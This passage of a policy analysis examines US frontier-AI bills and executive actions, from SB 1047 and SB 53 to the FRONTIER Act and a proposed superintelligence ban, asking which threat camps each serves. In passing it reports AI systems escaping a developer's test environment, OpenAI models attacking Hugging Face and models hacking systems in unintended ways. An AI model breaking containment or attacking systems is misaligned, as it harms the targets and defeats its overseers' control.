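| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No rule |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No rule |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Large computing clusters | Operators must check who their biggest customers are | No rule |
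| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 already had a mixed coalition of supporters, including Elon Musk, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic criticised an early version, then decided after amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models however people used them, and said this could give the public a false sense of security.

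Anthropic endorsed SB 53. After Newsom signed it, Meta called it a positive step and OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards harmony with federal rules. Dean Ball, who had opposed its predecessor, SB 1047, supported SB 53. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had written against SB 1047, helped lead the expert group whose advice SB 53 largely followed. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still objected that the state was regulating how developers build AI, and trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill.

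The two bills served nearly the same camps, so this is weaker evidence for the bridging strategy than it seems. The biggest change was in the burden on developers, which supports a simpler theory that large companies stop fighting a law once it requires little of them. By 2025, the state also had an expert report to follow, and Ball had become more convinced of the threat.

Serving several camps wasn't enough to make a measure law. California's SB 1047 served several camps and passed both houses of the legislature, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Hochul had the ban removed.

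### Essays written across the divide

Ball also wrote an essay with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expected superhuman AI within years and had supported SB 1047, which Ball opposed. About two weeks after the veto, they published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) in Time. They proposed that companies tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, even in an unreleased model. They also wanted companies to publish the goals and rules they train their models to follow and their reasons for thinking a model safe. Finally, they called for legal protection for employees who report dangers.

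A year later, Kokotajlo and other authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon escapes human control, wrote an essay with Narayanan and Kapoor. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in the magazine Asterisk, lists what the two sides accept. They agree that:

- AI will be at least as important as the internet;
- nobody has solved alignment, and AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems;
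- transparency, auditing and incident reporting are beneficial;
- governments need the capacity to follow what AI companies are doing;
- it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy;
- a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself out of public view, would be bad, and governments should watch for one.

They even agree that very powerful AI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology. They mostly disagree about whether it will.

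These essays are the best evidence that people with different threat models support the same measures, but none of the authors had to give anything up to sign. The essays list what each side accepts without ranking it, and Kokotajlo could agree with every item while thinking the whole list far too weak. The authors were also unusual in wanting to write with their opponents.

### What voters say

Large majorities of Americans in both parties support AI rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible.

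Voters also support targeted measures, which weakens this as evidence for bridging ones. When the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, surveyed Americans the same year, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. That is close to the halt that politicians treat as unrealistic. The questions differ too much to compare the 80% directly with the 64%, but voters clearly don't support only mild measures.

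Poll results also depend heavily on wording. In August 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 70% of Californians supported SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% support. Each described the bill differently to people who mostly had never heard of it. A legislator who saw both polls would learn mainly that voters had no settled view, and would probably pay more attention to the companies and campaigners who did.

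### The price of a federal law

The coalition faced its hardest test in Congress. On June 4, 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have made most of the states' approach national, with published safety frameworks, incident reports and outside auditors. In return, states could not have regulated AI model development for three years, although they could still have regulated how people used the models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and overridden a California law that makes developers summarise their training data.

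The sponsors had reason to ask for this because many companies wanted one set of rules instead of fifty, and any bill would need President Trump's signature. The White House thinks states should not regulate AI development at all because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

Groups that wanted mandatory transparency attacked the draft immediately. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the bill's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control and supported its audits, but opposed it over preemption. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech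 Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Opposition came from the right too. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). NetChoice, a technology industry group, disliked the audits because it thought they could expose trade secrets. Public Citizen, a consumer group, doubted that the government would have enough staff to enforce any of it.

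The draft bill also tried to offer something to everyone. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the bill's sponsors promoted better data on how AI affects jobs and more openness when AI contributes to mass layoffs. But the presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions answered with a "hard no" and called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry. The benefits for workers did not make up for taking powers away from states.

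### What the FRONTIER Act changed

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which kept only the parts of the draft that the Commerce Department would run. Its duties grow with the size of the developer:

| Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
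| Large developers: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI in three years | Follow a published framework; have a yearly compliance audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large developers: over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI in three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough |

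Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million, compared with at most $1 million under SB 53. Disobeying an emergency order to suspend a model could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

The bill also limits the officials who give such orders. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the commerce secretary would have to justify an order at a hearing if the developer requested one, courts could review the order, and Congress would receive a copy. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. People who fear concentrated power should like these limits, although officials could still restrict a model on other grounds, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

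The sponsors gave different reasons for supporting the bill, as one would expect of a bridging measure. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, contains statements from all six. Obernolte talked about catastrophic risk and American leadership. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, was pleased that the bill left start-ups alone. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to that week's news that an AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation a "four-alarm fire".

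Preemption was now narrower. States could not impose new obligations on developers for transparency, auditing or incident reporting about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, but would keep their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own use of AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft because of preemption, now called the bill the best proposal so far, according to *ICYMI* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The measure's usefulness against each threat had hardly changed in seven weeks, so the narrower preemption is the most likely reason for the group's switch.

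Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* collects praise for her bill from a wide range of people, including the general counsel of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, and the chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right. A sponsor's press release naturally quotes supporters, but several of them also asked for changes. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thought it by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, but still expected passing it to be "a pretty heavy lift". His institute had argued that the June draft should not pass without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers (Institute for Law & AI). Daniel King, also of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill's use of licensed verifiers because their methods can change without a new law. TechNet, an industry group, called the June draft a constructive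 starting point and welcomed further discussion, but did not endorse the new bill.

ARI was still unhappy about preemption. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson points out that states would lose their powers immediately, while the market for federal verifiers would take years to develop. The FRONTIER Act's preemption is permanent, whereas the June draft's expired after three years. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* adds that the new Commerce Department office would be weak, and that its head could raise the computing threshold for coverage but never lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, officials would need a new law to extend the rules to those models, and states could not step in.

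Someone's view of this bargain depends on how likely they think the federal system is to work. If it would reduce risk three times as much as the state laws when it worked, and not at all when it failed, replacing the state laws with it would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above one in three. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes auditing, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. This simple change would remove much of the gamble. States would still lose the freedom to go further later, which is what Carson objects to most.

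Anthropic had the same problem with its own bill. In October, Politico published a confidential draft the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, because evaluators would not need a licence and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

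### Where Congress stands

In August, Subramanyam pushed for a committee to consider the FRONTIER Act in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Later that month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (News From The States, 2026) found that Congress could plausibly pass only a fairly weak measure on electricity costs before the November elections.

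The FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to start again unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January. Members of the next Congress seem keener on strict rules, but Londono points out in the libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that any bill must survive a presidential veto. Opponents of preemption continue to resist. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A majority for the transparency rules themselves may not be enough to pass them, because the president wants state laws overridden and many supporters of transparency won't accept that.

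### Narrow bills that passed

Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of AI bills as of August, lists only one as enacted, and it addresses one specific harm. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

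The House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2, and no senator objected. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them campaigned for it, as did Melania Trump, and companies including Meta and Snap supported it. Some civil liberties groups warned that people would abuse the removal rule to censor lawful material, but their warnings had little effect. No transparency bill has attracted a coalition nearly this broad.

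That counts against the prediction, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. The fake pictures had already hurt people whom legislators could meet, and nobody doubted the cause, while most of the harm that frontier AI laws address is still a forecast. A narrow purpose is also clearly not enough by itself. Steptoe lists 27 bills under civil liberties and consumer protection, many of them very narrow, and only two had passed even one chamber, both about sexual images made without consent. A bill on chatbots and child safety, which Steptoe lists elsewhere, had also passed the House.

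No-regret measures are better compared with targeted measures against the dangers that divide the AI camps. Some of these have narrow support, such as the moratorium on data centres from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both on the left. Others are as bipartisan as the FRONTIER Act. A Democrat and a Republican introduced a bill to ensure that companies can shut down their AI systems, and senators from both parties want tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment to China. But a bill devoted to incident reporting, which every camp is supposed to want, had a single Republican sponsor. Steptoe listed none of these measures as having advanced beyond introduction.

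Congress can also enact controls aimed at China through the defence bill it passes every year. Because that bill has to pass, a measure attached to it needs determined sponsors more than a broad coalition. In October 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. Negotiators dropped it from the final law but kept limits on American investment in Chinese companies working on AI and advanced chips.

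### Why the state laws passed

Transparency laws have done much better in the states, but their appeal to several camps is not the only possible explanation. The laws put very little burden on the largest developers, because they mostly codified existing practice. The burden on developers would also explain why rules against releasing dangerous models failed in both California and New York.

Companies also wanted uniform rules. A developer that expects several states to legislate has good reason to support one mild law and hope the others copy it, as New York largely did. The desire for uniform rules also leads the industry to ask Congress to override state laws, so companies that supported the coalition in California later helped divide it in Washington.

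The incidents of 2026 don't fully explain the support for these measures. California's and New York's governors signed their laws in 2025, and Illinois legislators passed theirs in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. But that breach may well have helped the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Preemption became narrower at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the warmer reception.

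A fairer test would keep the terms of the deal the same and vary only the number of threats the measure is said to address. Researchers could describe one audit requirement to legislators' staff, presenting it to some as protection against biological weapons, to others as protection against rogue AI, and to the rest as protection against both. They could then ask everyone whether they would accept the audits in exchange for overriding state laws. If the last group were no more willing than the others, advocates would have little reason to expect serving more camps to make a measure easier to pass.

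## Did such measures survive the US federal reversals of 2025?

A measure with enough support to be adopted can still be lost when the government changes. When Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, federal officials were testing frontier models and preparing to require quarterly reports from developers. The testing continued under a new name, but the reporting never started, even though it would have helped against several threats and the companies had accepted the idea.

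### From January to December

On his first day in office, January 20, 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, according to the legal reference site CounselStack. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The new order also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI, and Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

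On May 13 the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last week. The rule changed the export controls on AI chips and added a control on the weights of some advanced closed models. According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2025), companies would have had to comply with parts of it two days later. The department told its officials not to enforce the rule before formally repealing it.

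On June 3, 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). But the center kept making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models.

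Congress, meanwhile, was considering the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Republicans had put in Trump's tax bill. Under the Senate's version, states had to comply to get additional federal money for broadband. Two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, supported the moratorium, and it was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Its opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, Inside Privacy reports. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican worried about child safety and privacy, negotiated a shorter version, but that deal collapsed. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

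The AI Action Plan followed on July 23. Although the administration presented it as a plan for winning a race, it included sections on testing AI models, federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, and research into interpretability and control.

On December 11 Trump tried to do by executive order part of what the Senate had refused to do. The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to ArentFox Schiff's *White House Issues Executive Order Seeking a National AI Policy Framework*. It also revived the threat to broadband money, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm Moore & Van Allen reports that the order called for a national standard that would override state laws, with exceptions for child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own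 use of AI. Safety rules for frontier developers were not exempt. But a president can't repeal a state law by order, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

### What was left of the earlier measures

By the end of 2025, Biden's main AI order, the reporting rule and the export control on model weights had all ended. His national security memorandum may have lasted. In July 2026, AGORA's entry *National Security Memorandum on AI* still listed it as enacted, but a document can easily stay listed that way after officials stop following it.

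The testing institute survived, but its purpose changed, and commentators disagreed about how much. MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the institute was continuing its "core mission under a new name" and credited bipartisan support. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

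How much was lost in the reversals depends on the threat. They did very little to weaken protection against biological weapons, because CAISI still tests for them. Protection against misalignment suffered more, because Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and in 2025 hardly anyone could demonstrate a serious loss of control.

### The abandoned reporting rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed the reporting rule in September 2024. It had sent developers a mandatory survey that January and wanted to conduct such surveys regularly.

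Under the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a company would email the bureau each quarter if it planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or to acquire a computing cluster above a certain size, within the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would have to cover the security of the training process, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of any tests in which people attacked the model to find its flaws. The bureau could add other questions as it learned more.

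The information collected under the rule would have been relevant to several threats. The bureau wanted to know whether a model made biological weapons easier to build, could find software vulnerabilities, or could copy itself. Its definition of a dangerous model included one that escapes human control through deception. Officials would also have learned who owned the largest computing clusters. But they would have had to keep the information confidential, so the rule offered little to people who fear the government itself.

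The burden would have been a little heavier than the occasional email that Winter and Bullock describe. The bureau expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among the five or so companies they had in mind, that is 1,000 hours each, or about half a year's work for one employee, which is still trivial for a frontier developer.

The companies mostly asked for adjustments. According to Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Anthropic wanted to report twice a year instead of four times, with more time to answer and more secure handling of the information. OpenAI wanted standardised questions and limits on how officials could use the answers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought one report a year was enough.

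The more serious objection was to the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the government should not use an emergency law in peacetime for purposes unrelated to defence production. Bullock thought this was a reasonable policy complaint but a weak legal argument, because the act defines national defence very broadly. Presidents of both parties had stretched it before, for instance to supply California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis.

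Bullock predicted in October 2024 that reporting requirements would remain unless the next administration scrapped the rule. Trump won the election weeks later, and the rule did not survive his revocation of Biden's order. The companies had not opposed the rule because its burden was light, but that gave them little reason to defend it.

The government could have used those reports when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. Under the rule's timetable, Anthropic would have had to report the training run by January 15 at the latest, so officials could have asked about the model's hacking abilities before the announcement. The bureau would still have needed people who understood the answers.

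### Breadth of purpose or legal form?

The survival of model testing suggests that a measure lasts if it serves enough purposes that a new government will support at least one of them. Another explanation is that institutions, agreements and statutes are harder to discard than orders and proposed rules.

| Measure | Threats it could help against | Legal form | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | Misuse, misalignment, a hostile state's lead | Proposed rule resting on a presidential order | Abandoned |
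| Export control on weights | Misuse, a hostile state's lead | Interim rule | Dropped before companies had to comply |
| Biden's order on AI infrastructure | A hostile state's lead | Presidential order | Revoked in July 2025 |
| National Security Memorandum | Several | Presidential memorandum | Apparently still in force |
| Model testing | Mainly misuse and a hostile state's lead | Government body without its own statute; voluntary agreements | Kept, with a narrower purpose |
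| State AI laws | Different for each law | State statutes | Kept |

The reporting rule is the strongest evidence against the idea that breadth helps a measure survive. It covered more threats than CAISI's present mandate does, and the Bureau of Industry and Security defended it in 2024 in terms that Trump's officials might have used, arguing that the reports were vital for national defence and for "furthering America's technological leadership". The infrastructure order was about competitiveness from the start, since it was meant to get data centres built on federal land. Trump revoked it but kept its aim, signing his own order on data centres the same day.

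Legal form explains more of the table, but if it means protection in law, it doesn't easily explain why CAISI survived. No statute created the AI Safety Institute, and Lutnick could probably have closed it about as easily as he renamed it. The important difference may be what happens when a new government does nothing. A proposed rule never takes effect unless officials finish it. An office with staff and signed agreements continues until somebody closes it, and that person has to explain the decision to the companies and members of Congress who find it useful. A state law stays in force until the legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

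Breadth seems to affect how a measure is used more than whether it survives. CAISI kept the purposes that the new administration shared and played down the others. After an election, a broad measure can therefore remain in place but no longer do what some of its supporters wanted.

The moratorium's breadth also helped the states in July 2025. It threatened so many kinds of law that it united opponents who cared about children, privacy, consumers and the powers of states, whatever they thought about rogue AI. SB 53, which passed that September, benefited from the moratorium's defeat, which many of those opponents had sought for other reasons.

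Trump's officials may also have simply removed whatever they associated with Biden. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump was still recalling how he had revoked "my predecessor’s attempt to paralyze this industry". The reporting rule named Biden's order as its basis, so renaming the rule could not have saved it. The measures most closely tied to Biden were usually also the weakest in law, so these cases can't show whether that tie or the legal weakness explains their removal.

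### What came back in 2026

Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026, after Mythos, to let CAISI examine their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had also submitted models.

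According to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), Trump was due to sign an order on frontier AI on May 21 but rejected it hours before, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. On June 2 he privately signed a weaker version.

One section of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs security agencies to develop a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out using that section to create a compulsory licence.

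The accord that six companies signed with Trump on September 29 added promises about internal controls and outside audits.

| | Reporting rule (2024 proposal) | June 2026 order | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes, with penalties | No | No |
| When the government learns of a model | Up to six months before training | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No set time |
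| Misuse | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks |
| Misalignment | Self-copying, escape from human control | Only if it shows up in hacking tests | Whether models work as their designers intended |
| Power concentration | Ownership of weights and clusters, in confidence | Nothing | Nothing |

The June order improves on the old rule by letting officials test the model itself instead of relying on the developer's answers. It is weaker in most other ways. Developers can refuse to take part. The order's 30-day period is counted from a model's release, so it never applies to a model that a company keeps for its own use, whereas the old rule applied to training. Because the threshold depends only on hacking ability, the order would not cover a model that could help design a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking, though CAISI might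 still test it under a voluntary agreement.

The September accord addressed misalignment again. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, after the summer's break-ins, the companies promised to try to stop their models from hacking systems "in unintended ways" and to have auditors assess whether models work as their designers intended. These promises are closer to what people worried about misalignment want than anything in the June order. But the companies would mostly be supervising themselves, and Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

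Neither document helped people worried about concentrated power, and the June order may have made their problem worse. It gives security agencies early access to the strongest models and a say in who else gets early access, under a test that the public can't see. On September 9 a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to release the framework that officials drew up under the order. The accord's audits would not do much about concentrated power either, because a model that is secretly loyal to the company's chief executive may be working as its designers intended.

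The measures that returned were therefore different and mostly weaker. Misuse, especially cyberattacks, remained the best-covered threat, while misalignment came back only after models had attacked real companies. The June order was also less voluntary in practice than on paper, since the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models less than two weeks later.

### One change of government

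One change of president in one country is weak evidence, and the cases in the table are not independent. Several of the measures depended on the same order, so revoking it was closer to one decision than to several. The measures were also very new. The reporting rule was four months old when Trump took office, and few people outside the government relied on it. Older programmes, like the insulation scheme for poor American households, are usually harder to end, whether or not they work.

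The next change of president, due in January 2029, should provide better evidence. The accord covers more threats than the June order does but has no legal force. If a new president from the other party lets it lapse while CAISI and the state laws continue, legal form will look like a better explanation than breadth for why measures survive. If the president keeps it, breadth will look more important, although by then the companies may keep their auditors and safety teams just because they already have them.

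Congress could make such measures harder to reverse before 2029. The House bill to write CAISI into law would make model testing harder to abolish. The FRONTIER Act would replace part of the states' role, which has lasted well so far, with a federal law. The rules would be more durable because only Congress could repeal them, but a hostile president could still leave the office that enforces them without a director or enough staff.

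## Do these measures do enough against what each camp fears most?

A measure can pass, survive a change of government and still do little about the danger it is meant to address. Transparency, incident reporting, government expertise and model testing all produce information. That information prevents a catastrophe only if people detect the danger, report it and understand the report, and someone with the authority to intervene does so in time.

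Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 60% chance of detecting that its model is dangerous. If it does, there is a 70% chance it tells the government, then a 70% chance officials understand the report, a 40% chance they have the power to stop the model, and a 50% chance they use it in time. The chance that every step works is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about 6%.

Doubling the chance that officials have the power they need, from 40% to 80%, doubles the result to 12%, while perfect reporting raises it only to about 8%. Even if companies detected and reported every danger and officials understood every report, the result would be only 20%, because officials would often lack the power to act or use it too late. Perfect authority and speed alone would raise it only to 29%, because officials would never learn of most dangers. Perfect reporting adds twice as many percentage points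 once authority has doubled, so making both changes adds more than the sum of their separate gains.

In reality, changing one step would change others. After the government shut off public access to Claude Mythos in June, Leicht and Phillips-Robins warned that executives who found dangerous biological abilities in their next model might hesitate to tell officials. If doubling the government's authority made companies report half as often, the result would fall back to 6%. A new power to stop models therefore needs compulsory reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Conversely, an alarming report can lead politicians to create a power they lacked.

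Companies also sometimes act on what they find without any official involvement, as Anthropic did when it suspended live internet access for its evaluations. The example doesn't account for such voluntary action, so it understates the value of information when companies are willing to act on it.

### What each camp would ask for

Each camp has a measure that it considers decisive, and the common package of transparency, reporting, expertise and testing doesn't include any of them.

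| Main fear | Decisive measure | What the common package adds | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | A halt or ban | Earlier warnings | Rarely lets anyone stop training or internal use |
| Misuse | Strong safeguards, DNA screening and other defences | Knowledge of what models can do | Doesn't protect people from an attack |
| The race itself | Agreements that each side can verify | Some view of rival companies | Gives rival states no proof of restraint |
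| A hostile state's lead | Chip controls and better security | Knowledge of rivals' models | Doesn't slow the rival |
| Power concentration | Binding limits on whoever controls the models | Some public scrutiny | Leaves the controller free to act |

The clearest example of what the misalignment camp demands is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban developing or deploying any such system, and would pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal regulator was running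 and had set clear rules for reviewing models.

Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that, after the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind engineer who thought the current path would most likely lead to existential catastrophe. But Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

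The ban would address the main gap in the common package because it would apply before a company had built the dangerous system. But AI models already outperform experts at many tasks, so a court might find that the ban's definition covers products people use today. Reason, a libertarian magazine, made this criticism in November. It also reported that Casar had called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

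The research on loss of control gives some support to both sides. Uuk and colleagues judged the evidence "weakly plausible", meaning that it was limited, not that the danger was unlikely. They recommended steady investment in evaluation instead of dismissal or short-term alarm. But strong evidence may require tests that no responsible researcher can run, so a government that refuses to consider a halt without it may wait indefinitely.

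Some of the decisive measures against misuse lie outside AI companies. DNA suppliers can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. An attacker can go to any supplier that doesn't do this, so screening works much better as a legal duty than as a voluntary practice. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also want governments to monitor for new pathogens and stockpile protective equipment. They think near-perfect protection against pathogens is almost impossible, so safeguards on models would still matter. A transparency law could reveal that a model had become good at designing viruses, but it would not provide DNA screening or protective equipment.

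People who fear the race itself want agreements that let each side check whether the other is keeping its promises. A rival government has no reason to trust a company's published safety framework. Fist and colleagues describe possible alternatives, such as spot checks on the computations that chips have run, or power meters that show what kind of work a data centre is doing. None of this technology is mature, and by some optimistic estimates barely 50 people worldwide are working on it. The Sanders and Casar bill would direct the US to seek international agreements against superintelligence, which would also be hard to verify.

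Those who want to stay ahead of a hostile state want limits on chip exports, which transparency laws don't provide. Timing is especially important because a government can't easily get chips back once they've been sold. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that if a shortage of computing power forces the US to choose between military and commercial uses, officials will have made the relevant export decisions months or years earlier. Critics of tighter controls reply that electricity is the real bottleneck and that there are enough chips for everyone.

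People worried about concentrated power want rules that bind the people in charge, such as a ban on AI-driven mass surveillance or a requirement that several independent people approve any retraining of a company's strongest model. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, tries to appeal to this camp by presenting the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs". But the bill would also create a cabinet department that could approve or refuse every advanced system. A president might be able to prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving the department unstaffed, or could favour particular companies by staffing it with loyalists.

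### How mild measures could do harm

None of these gaps is a reason to reject the common package if stronger measures can follow later, but some supporters of stronger measures worry that the package makes those measures less likely.

Politicians have limited time and attention. A committee that spends a year negotiating an incident reporting bill has less time for DNA screening, and the legislators who pass it may feel that they have dealt with AI. *Costly Distractions*, by Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, makes the related argument that policies encouraging people to change their own behaviour can complement taxes and mandates in principle, but in practice compete with them for the attention of the public and policymakers.

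A mild measure may also reassure people more than it should. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) warns that a public promise can make a company seem to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing, and that voluntary measures often lack any way to monitor compliance. This criticism applies more to the White House accord of September 2026 than to California's SB 53, because the state's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its published framework.

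The most direct harm comes from giving up stronger state rules in exchange for a federal transparency law. That trade would be part of the law, so opponents could demonstrate the harm without showing that the law had changed anyone's attitude.

### Nudges and a carbon tax

The best-known psychological evidence on whether mild policies weaken support for strong ones comes from climate policy. In six experiments published in 2019, three behavioural scientists tested whether Americans became less willing to adopt a carbon tax when they could also adopt a "nudge". The nudge would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. It would cost people very little but cut emissions much less than the $40-a-ton tax.

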